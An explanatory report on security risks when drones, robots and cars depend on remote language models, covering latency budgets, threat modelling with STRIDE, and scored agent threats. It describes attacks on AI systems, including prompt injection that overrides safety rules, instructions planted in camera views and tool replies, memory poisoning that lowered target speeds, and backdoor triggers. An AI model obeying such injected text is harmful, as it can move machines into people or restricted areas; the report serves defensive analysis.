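# Security risks of vehicles and drones that rely on remote language models

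## What does it mean for a vehicle or drone to rely on a remote language model?

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and often images, that takes in words or pictures and produces text. Engineers have begun to use these models to decide what drones, robots and vehicles should do next. Many of the models are too large to run on board, so they run on an edge server or in the cloud. An edge server is a computer near the vehicle, for example at a roadside unit, a cell site or a drone's ground station. The cloud is a distant data centre that many customers share and another company usually runs. A model in either place is a remote model. The vehicle sends it a description of the scene and acts on the plan that comes back.

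Relying on a remote language model puts a wireless link, and usually someone else's computers, between the cameras and motors of a vehicle or drone. How serious a fault in either is depends on what the machine relies on the model for, how often it does so, and what it can still do without a response.

### One request, followed round the loop

Suppose an operator tells a drone to check a barn roof for storm damage. The drone's cameras take pictures, while its satellite receiver and motion sensors measure its position, speed and tilt. Software turns this data into a scene description, which may be just a few compressed images and a line of numbers, or a list of objects that a separate detector has identified. The software then adds the operator's instruction and a list of the actions the drone can perform. Together, these form the prompt, the input the model responds to.

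A radio sends the prompt over the uplink to an edge server on the network, which may run the model itself or pass the prompt on to the cloud. Either way, a computer with powerful graphics processors performs inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer. The answer might be a route, a short program or a single order such as "fly to this point". It travels back over the downlink to the on-board controller, the software that keeps the aircraft stable and turns plans into thrust. After the drone moves, its cameras have a new view and the next request begins. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes this return path as a feedback loop, in which the model receives the result of each step and can correct the rest of the plan.

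*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a design in which a robot relies on a model running on a server. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a relative of the language model that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements instead of text. A program on the robot's side keeps the latest pictures from an overhead camera and two wrist cameras. At a set rate, it sends them to the server with the instruction and the robot's current state. The server returns an "action chunk", a short run of consecutive movements. The first few movements may already be out of date by then, so the program estimates how long the exchange took and works out where in the chunk to start. A separate process issues the commands one at a time at the robot's full control rate, so a slow reply does not hold up the motors.

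*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) measures the delay between observation and action from when the robot perceives the scene to when it receives the corresponding action. As *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out, the cloud's response describes the scene as it was when the camera captured it, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts. A plan is stale if it fitted the captured scene but no longer fits the current one.

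### Why the model sits elsewhere and the fast control does not

The main reasons for moving the model off the vehicle are weight and electricity. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) cites an on-board design by Zhao and Lin that ran a model of 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) at five to six tokens per second while drawing up to 220 watts. A token is a word or part of one, so a sixty-token plan, about two sentences long, takes at least ten seconds at that speed. The same battery also has to keep the aircraft flying. A remote model removes that load from the aircraft and lets the operator use the largest models available. Weight matters less for cars, but *Waving the Double-Edged Sword* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an overview of connected vehicles, lists purchase cost, energy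 use and hardware maintenance as obstacles to putting heavy computing in every production vehicle.

Model size does not always prevent a model from running on board, though. Google DeepMind has offered a robot model that runs on the robot itself since June 2025, and developers keep bringing small models closer to large ones in capability. So developers often choose a remote model because it is more capable, even though the vehicle or drone then depends on the link.

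A quadcopter has to correct its tilt hundreds of times a second or it falls. In the systems that Ramos Silva and Burke describe, the flight controller makes these corrections without the model, the cloud or the network, while the model works on a timescale of seconds. They conclude that delays from hundreds of milliseconds up to seconds are acceptable for the model's commands, since the aircraft stays stable even if the link is slow or fails. They are right about stability, but a stable drone can still fly into a power line that was not in the picture it sent to the model.

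Robot arms leave less time to spare. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), a survey, describes a two-armed robot that needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. Its VLA runs on a data-centre processor because it needs too much memory and would run too slowly on the robot's own hardware. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds. Moving the images around locally takes another 6 to 18 milliseconds with the usual robotics software, or 1.5 to 3 with the camera makers' own. That leaves between 2 and about 28 milliseconds for the network round trip. At the lower end, the design barely works even when nothing goes wrong.

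Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) deals with the delay of a remote model by splitting the model into two parts. The large part, the "backbone", runs in the cloud, and its developers reduced its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. A small decoder on the robot's own computer turns the backbone's output into movements and compensates for the delay. Going from a raw camera image to a chunk of actions takes about 250 milliseconds, but the robot can execute 50 actions a second because each chunk contains several. The arm therefore moves smoothly, but each action is based on an image at least about 250 milliseconds old, which is enough time to execute a dozen actions.

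### Adviser, planner, commander

Remote models differ a good deal in how much authority they have, and the word "controlled" in a paper's title does not settle it.

A vehicle relies least on a remote language model when the model only offers suggestions or interpretations, and a person or an onboard system makes the decision. Liu and colleagues propose a similar architecture without language models. In it, the cloud supplies city-wide travel suggestions, roadside servers help nearby vehicles coordinate, and each vehicle must still avoid collisions by itself when the cloud and roadside servers are unavailable. If a model used in this way becomes unavailable, the vehicle should lose only some convenience or foresight.

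A mission planner has more influence because it turns a goal into steps that other software carries out. In the simplest version, the model plans only once. Ramos Silva and Burke reviewed 22 earlier systems that connect language models to drones and found that in twelve of them the model produces a program, a mission file or a parsed instruction and then has no further role in controlling the drone. Losing the connection after take-off has little effect on such a drone, but a bad plan is a serious problem because the model is no longer involved to revise it.

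Other planners stay connected while the robot works, such as Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which developers reach over the internet through Google's programming interface. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the model as a "high-level brain for robots". It works from a continuous video feed, picks the next step and hands the movement to a lower-level model. In one demonstration, it directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. The model also has to determine when each step is complete, and its published scores for this are modest. When asked to place video frames in one of five bands of progress towards finishing a task, it chose the right band 57.4% of the time.

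At the far end of the range, the model issues individual commands through tool calls, which are structured requests for software to take an action, such as "take off" or "fetch this map". The software executes each call and returns the result, and the model then issues the next call, until the job is done. Yuan and colleagues rate such systems on a five-level scale, from the language model as parser, which only translates a human instruction, to the language model as autopilot. They placed their own work on the first level because they judged general-purpose models not yet capable of more. Ramos Silva and Burke adopt the same scale and place their work on the fourth level, where the model commands a real aircraft and a human safety pilot stands by. The robot arm in *Gemini Robotics* relies on a remote model even more in one respect, since it needs new output from the cloud part of the model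 several times a second to keep moving usefully.

### How a sentence becomes a flight command

Two open standards carry most of the traffic in the newest drone systems, and both reappear in this report's discussions of attacks on the command path.

MAVLink is the common command protocol for drones. A ground station uses it to send orders, such as to arm the motors, take off or go to a coordinate, and the aircraft uses it to report its position, attitude, battery level and flight mode. The two dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, accept MAVLink and run on millions of vehicles. "Autopilot" here means the firmware on the flight-controller board, which is the drone's on-board controller in the sense used above.

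The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, does a comparable job on the language model's side. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and gave it to a Linux Foundation body the following year. An MCP server publishes a machine-readable list of tools, and any application that supports MCP can offer those tools to whichever model it uses. Before MCP, every pairing of a model with a drone needed its own custom code.

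Ramos Silva and Burke join the two standards in a program called DroneServer. The model has no connection to DroneServer, so an application on the operator's side passes information between them. First, the application asks DroneServer for its list of tools and gets back 98 of them. It then translates the list into the format that the model's provider requires and includes it in every request, which adds about 22,000 tokens each time. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The application makes the call, and DroneServer checks it and either refuses it or sends a MAVLink message to the aircraft. A July 2026 revision of MCP removed the opening handshake and made each call self-contained, which changes the first step for newer systems but leaves the others the same.

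One of the 98 tools only adds a delay. The designers included it because a model without one tends to order take-off and then immediately order flight to a destination, so the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height. Both commands are valid, but the model does not account for how long take-off takes.

### What is in service and what is research

Driverless taxis are the most visible autonomous vehicles, and the best-documented fleet, Waymo's, does not use a remote language model to drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had around 3,000 vehicles in ten American cities in July 2026. Its *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer inside the car that turns raw sensor data into driving commands in real time. Waymo calls this "edge compute", a term that can also refer to a roadside server. The computer uses a chip Waymo designed and performs more than 1,000 trillion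 machine-learning operations a second, according to the Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch's *Waymo、独自設計5nm ASIC搭載の自動運転向け車載コンピューティングシステムを公開* (2026). A small drone could not carry a comparable computer.

Large models still shape how these cars drive, but they do so during training. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes how engineers train a very large "teacher" model, then use it to train a compact "student" that fits in the car, a method known as distillation. NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for using a large reasoning AV model* (2026) recommends the same division to other carmakers, with a teacher of 10 billion parameters in the data centre and distilled models in the vehicle. One reason is speed, since a model that reasons token by token can take a long and unpredictable time to respond. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more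 similar than people think* gives this as the reason Waymo runs a second neural network beside its vision-language model.

A chatbot in a robotaxi doesn't show that a language model is driving the car. Waymo's newest taxis have Google's Gemini as a cabin assistant, which can change the temperature or recommend a café. According to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla’s Grok Playbook Meets Its Match?*, Waymo describes the assistant as independent of the driving system and without access to real-time vehicle data. Tesla also keeps its Grok assistant separate from its driving software.

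Remote models have got further in robots. Google DeepMind released its newest system in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. It runs on cloud servers, which adds delay, and so far only partner companies can use it. Humanoid robots equipped with it have assembled car components at several Mercedes-Benz plants in Europe with a 96% success rate, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which cites an Ars Technica article. Google DeepMind also makes models that run on the robot's own computer. Its July 2026 range included one, as SiliconANGLE reported at launch, and Parada's 2025 announcement of the first such model promoted its ability to work without a data network.

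Drones that use language models are mostly still at the research stage. Ramos Silva and Burke looked at 22 earlier systems and counted every family of models that each had actually run, which gave 59 cases. They could verify that the model ran locally in 23 cases and in the cloud in 24, while the papers did not disclose where it ran in the other 12. "Local" here means only that the model ran on the researchers' own equipment. For example, one system described as "cloud-controlled" ran all its models on a laptop on the ground. Only one of the 22 systems, from the literature on drone swarms, carried its model aboard the aircraft in flight. In almost every local case, then, a real flight would still depend on a radio link to the model, though a shorter one than a cloud model would need.

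Only nine of the 59 cases used a real aircraft, and four of those ran the model locally, so at most five used a cloud model. Work on swarms, where one model directs several drones, also relies on simulation. Iannoli and colleagues connected six different models to a group of drones through MCP, entirely in a simulator. Ramos Silva and Burke have since flown real quadcopters with models from six providers. Flight experience remains limited, and success rates from simulators are weak evidence of what happens over a bad mobile connection.

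### Four security goals

Computer security traditionally has three goals. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it. For a drone with a remote model, this covers the camera images, location and operator's instructions that leave the vehicle with each request. Integrity means that nobody can alter the data or software without detection, so that the vehicle receives the plan the model produced. Availability means that the service works when the vehicle needs it. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker within radio range of a connected vehicle can threaten all three, for instance by exploiting protocol flaws to read or falsify messages, or by jamming the channel.

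Physical safety, meaning that the machine does not injure people or damage things, should be listed separately from security and privacy. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 96 papers on robots that run on large models, instead treats safety as the physical consequence of failures in security and privacy. This keeps the categories simple, and it fits the case in which an intruder rewrites a command and a robot hits someone.

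Confidentiality, integrity and availability are less useful for describing failures that involve no breach. A plan can reach a car privately, unaltered and on request, and still send it into a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took its picture. Whether a command is dangerous also depends on where the robot is. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is harmless in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff edge. A robot's filter therefore has to take account of the robot's location, whereas a chatbot's filter can block a forbidden sentence wherever it appears.

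The older goals can also conflict, and the choice between them then has to be based on safety. For example, a drone might protect integrity by rejecting any command whose origin it cannot verify. But if its battery is failing over a crowd and it rejects a genuine order to divert to an empty field, the rule makes the situation more dangerous.

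## Where can an attacker reach such a system?

An attacker can pursue any of these goals wherever data enters the system from outside. A robot with a remote model has many such places, because it takes in data from its operator, the cloud, cameras on the walls, web services, a radio link and the scene in front of it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps them for one design. It is a threat analysis, in which the researchers went through a diagram of the system with a checklist to identify what could go wrong, but ran no attacks on a robot.

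### The system they drew

The design consists of a ground robot, an edge server and a language model in the cloud. The edge server runs five programs. The first receives the operator's instructions, and the second turns camera images and sensor readings into a description of the scene. The third builds the prompt, and the fourth exchanges messages with the model. The fifth, the orchestrator, turns the model's plan into commands for the robot. The server also stores a memory of the current session, a library of the robot's skills, and the standing instructions and safety rules that go into each prompt.

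Nagaraja and colleagues draw one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. A trust boundary marks where data passes between parts of a system controlled by different parties. The operator, the external camera, outside services such as maps, the physical surroundings and the cloud model all lie outside both boundaries. The model's placement is the most important choice because the robot cannot plan without the model, but the people who run the robot control neither the model's training nor the computers it runs on. They therefore assume that any plan from the model might be unsafe, even if nobody has interfered with it.

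The attackers start without privileged access to any of the computers. They might have access to the network path, control an outside service, type instructions as a user or put something in front of a camera. One kind of attacker has enough time alone with the robot to fit hardware between its camera and its computer.

### A checklist of six threats

Microsoft's STRIDE checklist is named after the initials of six types of threat. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues pair each type with the security property it breaks. Three of these properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other three concern who is acting, what they are allowed to do and whether they can later deny their actions.

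| Threat | Property it breaks | Example on a robot with a remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A fake server poses as the cloud model and sends its own plans |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone on the network changes a destination on its way to the robot |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An operator gives a dangerous order and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper learns the robot's position and mission |
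| Denial of service | Availability | A jammer cuts the link to the robot |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A junior user exploits a flaw to gain an administrator's powers |

To apply STRIDE, analysts draw a data flow diagram of the programs, stored data, outside parties and the flows between them, then ask which threats apply to each part. An attacker can read, alter or block a data flow. An outside party can be an impostor, or can deny having done something. A running program is open to all six STRIDE threats. Nagaraja and colleagues use a variant called STRIDE-per-interaction, which concentrates on flows that cross a trust boundary and examines each flow and both of its ends.

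The method has known weaknesses. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that the six types overlap, since an attacker who gains extra privileges can usually tamper with data as well. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. They also say that protecting every component does not prove the whole system secure, because threats often appear only when engineers join systems designed under different assumptions. Connecting a chat model to a motor controller is a fairly extreme case of joining such systems.

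STRIDE is also older than these systems. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises practitioners to extend such methods to cover AI. Nagaraja and colleagues do this by drawing on three public catalogues of attacks, one each for ordinary computer networks, machine learning and language models. They also add physical safety as a separate goal.

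A threat list produced with STRIDE can contain many errors. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system with sensors, a gateway and a cloud service, a layout not far from a robot's. For the average team using the per-interaction variant, only 43% of the listed threats were correct. Some of the errors were clerical, because the researchers counted a threat as wrong if the team left out its description. In an earlier experiment with 110 students, the figure for the same variant was 58%. Most of the students in the 2022 experiment were new to the method, so experienced analysts should do better. But the experiment didn't measure how many threats the teams missed, and missed threats are a worse problem than wrong entries for someone defending a robot.

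### The six crossings

The first place where data crosses a boundary is the operator's interface, which takes instructions in ordinary language and returns status reports. The main threat is prompt injection, meaning text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The interface can check that a message is properly formed but cannot determine its purpose. Only an insider could carry out this attack without a stolen password. Tampering with the status reports is less obvious and nearly as useful to an attacker, since an operator who sees a normal report has no reason to press stop.

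The link between the edge server and the cloud model carries the most valuable data in both directions. Each outgoing prompt contains the mission, the scene, the session history and the safety rules, and the provider may keep a copy. The model's plan returns over the same link, and Nagaraja and colleagues consider this the most consequential data flow in the design. An adversary in the middle, who can read and change messages on the network path, could replace a safe plan with a different one. The model can also produce a bad plan without an attacker's involvement, such as one that orders full speed in a confined space. Such a plan has the right format, so software that checks only the format will pass it on.

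An external camera gives a wider view than the robot's own sensors, but someone other than the robot's operator may run it. An attacker could substitute a different video feed, or edit the frames to add an object or remove a real obstacle. An attacker without access to the camera could still place something in its view, such as a patch designed to confuse the image software or a sign with instructions on it.

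The edge server can call external tools, such as weather and map services, and receives the replies itself. The cloud model can also call these tools while planning, but that exchange happens entirely on the provider's side, where the edge server cannot inspect it. A compromised service could insert instructions into its reply. An attacker can also extract data by getting the model to call an address the attacker controls and include mission details in the request.

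The wireless link from the edge server to the robot carries the robot's movement commands. An attacker on this link could alter a command, or record a valid one and replay it later when it is no longer safe. Jamming is cruder, but a robot without a fail-safe might keep carrying out its last command. If an attacker changes the robot's report from "failed to avoid obstacle" to "succeeded", the orchestrator plans the next step using the wrong position for the robot.

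The last crossing is between the robot and its surroundings, where the attacker needs no network. Altered signs and printed patches can mislead the camera, and false satellite signals can shift the robot's estimate of its position. Fake laser returns can make the robot detect obstacles that do not exist. Sound at the right frequency can make a motion sensor report turns that never happened. In 2022, researchers also demonstrated an attack that inserts interference into the cable between a camera and its processor, which gets past any check that software makes later.

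The same list applies to drones, with some changes of emphasis. An attacker would find it harder to fit hardware to a drone because it spends its working time out of reach, but its radio link is longer and false satellite signals are a bigger concern. Nagaraja and colleagues do not rank the threats for either kind of machine, which limits how useful the list is to an engineer with a fixed budget. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, including Volvo Group staff, compared two methods of threat analysis in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in the same time with either method, but those using a variant called eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones.

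### Three kinds of attack at the same doors

Different security specialists usually study different kinds of attack. Network engineers deal with interception and stolen passwords, machine-learning researchers with images that fool a classifier, and a newer group with prompts that mislead language models. The main finding of Nagaraja and colleagues is that these attacks are not confined to separate parts of the system. On the wireless link, for example, an attacker might alter a command, distort the sensor data sent back, or use the robot's own camera to send a written instruction to the model.

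The paper's lists support a slightly weaker version of this. Network, language and perception attacks all appear at the external camera and on the wireless link, but the lists include no perception attacks at the operator's interface, the cloud link or the external tools. Even so, a defence against one kind of attack can leave the system open to another. Encryption stops people from changing a plan in transit, but it also protects a plan that was already malicious. Similarly, a model that resists every prompt injection is no help if someone rewrites its answer afterwards.

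### Three routes from an input to a movement

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three attack chains from an outside input to an unsafe movement, each exposing a different flaw in the design.

The first route is through the operator's instructions. An attacker with a login submits a task worded to override the model's safety rules. The interface accepts it because it is a well-formed message. The prompt builder adds the session history, the safety rules and the scene, and the server sends everything to the cloud. If the attacker's wording overrides the rules, the model returns a plan that takes the robot into an obstacle or a restricted area. The orchestrator then matches each step to a skill in its library and sends the commands.

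Nothing between the operator and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. The only safeguard is the model's refusal, and the attacker has written the prompt to prevent that. This is the best supported of the three chains, since two earlier projects, RoboPAIR and BadRobot, got robots to perform harmful actions this way. The diagram doesn't show that robots in general lack an independent check. DroneServer, the drone interface that Ramos Silva and Burke built, examines each tool call and can refuse it.

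In the second chain, the attacker puts written or otherwise manipulated material in view of the external camera. The vision software includes the attacker's words in its description of the scene, and the prompt builder pastes that description into the same prompt as the genuine instructions. The model may then follow the attacker's words as instructions, so the image can change the whole plan. With an older vision system, a doctored image could usually do little more than make the software mistake one object for another.

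The third attack chain uses the tools that the cloud model calls directly. Suppose the model queries a site database that an attacker has compromised and retrieves a fake new policy suspending obstacle avoidance in one zone of the site. The model plans accordingly. The edge server receives an ordinary-looking plan with no record of the query, so it cannot check the source. An operator could reduce this risk by turning off the provider's tools and having the edge server make all the calls. This would be less convenient, but the server would at least receive each reply before the model did.

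For the second and third chains, Nagaraja and colleagues cite attacks on image-reading models and on ordinary language-model applications. Each step is plausible, but those sources do not show a complete attack that ends with a robot moving. Any of the three chains could also keep working after the attacker has left. If the attacker's text gets into the session memory, the prompt builder will retrieve it again in later requests.

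All three chains pass through the orchestrator just before the robot moves, so a check there would apply to all of them. However, a check based on fixed rules about speed and distance would miss any harmful plan that follows those rules.

### No record of who gave the order

Repudiation, in its everyday form, means doing something and then plausibly denying it, as when a customer disputes a card payment they made. For a robot, the more general problem is the lack of a trustworthy record of who or what caused an action. Repudiation gets less attention than the other five threats, and the students in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment found few examples of it or of elevation of privilege.

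If the robot drove into a worker, investigators could not determine the cause in the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse. The operator may have ordered it, the model may have produced a bad plan from a reasonable order, the camera may have wrongly shown a clear aisle, or someone on the network may have changed the command. None of the programs keeps a signed log that would reveal later changes. The cloud provider gives no cryptographic proof of which answer its model produced, and the camera does not sign or reliably timestamp its frames. This lack of evidence has the same cause at all six crossings.

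OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter afterwards. Such logs would narrow the list of suspects and make it harder for an operator to blame the model or for a provider to blame the operator. They would not prevent the collision, and they can accurately record a false camera image. The edge server's owner can build half of this logging alone, by signing what the server sends and receives, but needs the provider's cooperation for the other half.

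### Two agents in a car

Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, instead consider cars, including those with a human driver, and organise their analysis by what each AI agent is allowed to do. An agent here is a model-based program that can remember, plan and use tools.

The design has two agents. The personal agent talks to the occupants, remembers their preferences, consults services such as maps and charging networks, and works out what the person wants. It passes this on as a goal, without naming a manoeuvre. The driving-strategy agent combines the goal with the traffic and the road ahead and proposes a specific action, such as a lane change or a following distance. Neither agent can steer, and every proposal goes to a safety check, which the ground robot lacked. This fixed-rule software compares the proposal with limits on acceleration, distances to other objects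 and traffic law. It can approve the proposal, ask for another or substitute a more cautious one.

The fifteen threats come from OWASP's list for AI agents. Four closely resemble STRIDE types: identity spoofing, privilege compromise, resource overload and repudiation. Three corrupt the information the agents rely on: poisoned memory, poisoned messages between agents, and an invented detail that grows as later steps build on it. Three concern goals: a distorted version of what the user wants, an agent whose priorities have drifted, and a rogue agent that works outside its role. Two involve tools, through misuse or through malicious code that a tool runs. The last three involve people. An attacker can overwhelm the driver with requests for confirmation, a user can play the agents off against each other, and an agent can exploit the user's trust.

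Eslami and Yu mainly argue that many of these attacks would get past the safety check because they produce driving that is wrong without being physically reckless. They tested this with a Llama 3.1 language model and no vehicle. In one test, they put a false note in the personal agent's memory suggesting that the car should stay below about 45 km/h because of a minor fault. Across eight driving scenarios, the target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60. In another test, false roadside information cut one target from about 90 km/h to 36. The check approved the lower speeds in both tests. Driving at 36 km/h may be unsafe on a road where others are doing 90, and a check that considered the traffic behind might have rejected that speed. The tests show that false text can change the target speed, but not how a car would then behave.

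### How the severity scores work

Unlike Nagaraja and colleagues, Eslami and Yu score their threats. They rate each threat low, medium, high or critical (1 to 4) on its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the system's goals. They add the four ratings to get a score from 4 to 16, and count 14 or more as critical. They repeat the scoring for a human driver and for an autonomous car, each with agents of low, medium and high capability.

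Memory poisoning is an example of this pattern. The ratings below follow the order just given, and the last column gives the average of the totals that Eslami and Yu report for all fifteen threats.

| Who drives | Capability of the agents | Memory poisoning | Average of all fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Low | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 5.5 |
| Human | Medium | 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 9.3 |
| Human | High | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 | 11.6 |
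| Car | Low | 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 (printed as 7) | 8.2 |
| Car | Medium | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 | 11.6 |
| Car | High | 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 15 | 13.5 |

In a car with a human driver and weak agents, a false memory leads to a bad suggestion that the driver can ignore, but it can shape the car's behaviour for weeks if the agents are capable and there is no driver. Ten of the fifteen threats reach the critical band in that second case. Going from weak to capable agents adds five or six points to the average rating, while removing the driver adds only two or three, a difference the paper doesn't emphasise. By these ratings, a human-driven car with highly capable agents is on average as exposed as an autonomous car with moderately capable ones.

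Eslami and Yu's tables do not support their claim that autonomous operation amplifies every category of threat. With highly capable agents, the score for overwhelming the human falls from 8 to 7 when the car drives itself, which makes sense because there is no longer a driver to overwhelm. The scores for resource overload, user attacks on the agents and manipulation of the user do not change.

Adding up the four ratings causes a bigger problem because it treats them as interchangeable, which they plainly aren't for a car. An attack that can kill someone but is obvious, brief and doesn't change the system's goals would score 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, which counts as low. An attack that hardly affects safety but gets the top rating on everything else would score 13, one point short of critical. CERT/CC's *representing information*, guidance from a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws,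 warns against turning qualitative judgements into calculations without justification. The scores also leave out how likely an attack is and what it would cost to carry out.

It is also unclear whether other experts would give the same ratings. Eslami and Yu publish one set of ratings and report no measure of agreement. The best comparison is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10 and has far more detailed instructions. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score common flaws and found that they disagreed on several parts of the rating. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% changed at least one severity rating. A difference of a point or two between Eslami and Yu's threats therefore means very little. The broad rise from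 4 to 15 is more believable, mainly because the reasons for it are easy to follow.

### What neither map covers well

Nagaraja and colleagues analyze only a single robot. If one model controlled a group of drones, a single poisoned plan could reach every aircraft at once, and the drones' messages to each other would add crossings that aren't on the map.

They also exclude attacks on the model's supply chain, such as poisoned training data. Gong and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in a robot's model. The model performed normally until the trigger appeared. Most of these attacks required control over the training. The review also includes a case of malicious code in a security package for ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Eslami and Yu mention tampered updates and altered model weights but don't score them. They worked from a list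 of fifteen threats. OWASP's December 2025 edition has seventeen, adding supply-chain compromise and abuse of the protocols that connect agents and tools. One of these protocols is MCP, which the newest drone systems use to pass on commands.

Nagaraja and colleagues leave the supply chain out of their analysis, which matters more for the edge server and the robot than for the cloud model. They already assume that any plan from the cloud could be unsafe, and a plan from a poisoned model arrives over the same link as any other. But they also assume that attackers start outside the edge server and the robot, and a malicious software package would start inside one of them.

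## How late can a remote model's answer be before it is dangerous?

At several of these entry points, an attacker can do harm just by delaying the plan. A busy network or a long answer can have the same effect without an attacker. The longest safe delay depends on how fast the scene is changing and how much room the vehicle has. For a car in traffic, it is usually well under a second.

### Where the time goes

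Let T be the whole delay from taking the picture to acting on the answer:

T = capture + uplink + queue + reading the prompt + (output tokens × time per token) + downlink + checking

The queue is the wait for a free processor on a server that other customers also use. The model then reads the whole prompt before writing its answer one token at a time. Finally, the vehicle checks the plan before following it. Meanwhile, the vehicle travels a distance equal to its speed times T.

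The figures below are illustrative, not measured. They assume a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a remote model that normally writes a 60-token plan at 15 milliseconds per token.

| Stage | Normal answer (ms) | Answer of 600 tokens (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 100 | 100 |
| Uplink | 40 | 40 |
| Queue | 50 | 50 |
| Reading the prompt | 200 | 200 |
| Writing the answer | 900 | 9,000 |
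| Downlink | 30 | 30 |
| Checking | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,340 | 9,440 |
| Distance travelled | 18.6 m | 131 m |

Over those 18.6 metres, the on-board controller still steers and may brake for an obstacle, but the remote model's answer is based on a scene about four car lengths back. If an attacker gets the model to write 600 tokens, the distance grows to 131 metres, even though the link works perfectly and the plan may have been good for the original scene.

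Writing the answer takes two-thirds of the normal delay in this example, and it can take more in practice. *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) describes a test in which video from a humanoid robot was streamed to a model with 11 billion parameters. Writing accounted for more than 85% of the delay, even though answers were limited to 50 tokens. The full exchange took 1,600 ms with the model on an edge server and 1,685 ms with it in the cloud, so moving it closer saved only about 5%. The edge server also ran a compressed copy of the model on different hardware, so the difference may not be due to distance alone. A model with 2 billion parameters cut the cloud's delay by more than half, but it answered only 28% of the questions in a robotics test correctly, compared with 41% for the larger model.

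### When a plan expires

A vehicle can guard against stale plans by giving each one an expiry time. It stamps each plan with the time the image used by the model was taken, and discards the plan if the scene may have changed by more than the safety margin since then. The maximum age is the margin divided by the speed at which the vehicle and an obstacle could approach each other. With a 5-metre margin at 50 km/h, a plan expires after 0.36 seconds, or 0.18 seconds if another car could be coming the other way at the same speed.

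A plan's age has to be measured from when the camera took the picture. If it were measured from when the server sent the plan, a plan that took nine seconds to write would count as new. The vehicle can record the time of each picture under its request number, so that it doesn't depend on the server's clock.

This rule would make the remote model in the example useless for steering at 50 km/h. Everything except writing the answer takes 440 ms, so the answer would arrive too late even if the model wrote it instantly. To use an answer that takes 1,340 ms with a 5-metre margin, the car would have to stay below about 13 km/h. With the 9,440 ms answer, the limit would be 1.9 km/h, less than half walking pace.

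A single expiry time for a whole plan is therefore too crude. "Turn left at the next junction" may remain good advice for a minute, while "move into the left lane now" may be wrong within half a second. A plan keeps ageing while the vehicle carries it out, so the vehicle has to check the plan's age again before each step. An attacker can also exploit an expiry rule by delaying every answer until just after its limit, which leaves the vehicle with no usable plan. The vehicle then needs something safe to do by itself, as it would if it lost its connection.

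A robot can try to correct an old plan instead of discarding it. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* describes a design in which the cloud model plans from a delayed image while a small vision model on the robot processes the current one. Another small network on the robot combines the outputs of both models and produces the movements. This could adjust a grasp after a cup has moved a few centimetres, but it is less likely to help if someone has taken the cup away. There is also no guarantee that a trained network's corrections will be safe.

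### What delay does to a robot's work

A remote model can be faster than an on-board one. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compares a robot's own computer with powerful edge servers reached over Wi-Fi 7, and reports up to about three times less delay with a server, including the time on the network.

In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affects robots' success rates, using test systems with both Wi-Fi and a private 5G network. In one task, two robot arms had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. They succeeded 80% of the time with a good connection to an edge server. Adding a random delay averaging 10 ms in each direction lowered the success rate to 70%. A faster processor brought it back to 80%. With a similar added delay, a wheeled robot's success rate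 at avoiding a hidden obstacle fell from 100% to 80%.

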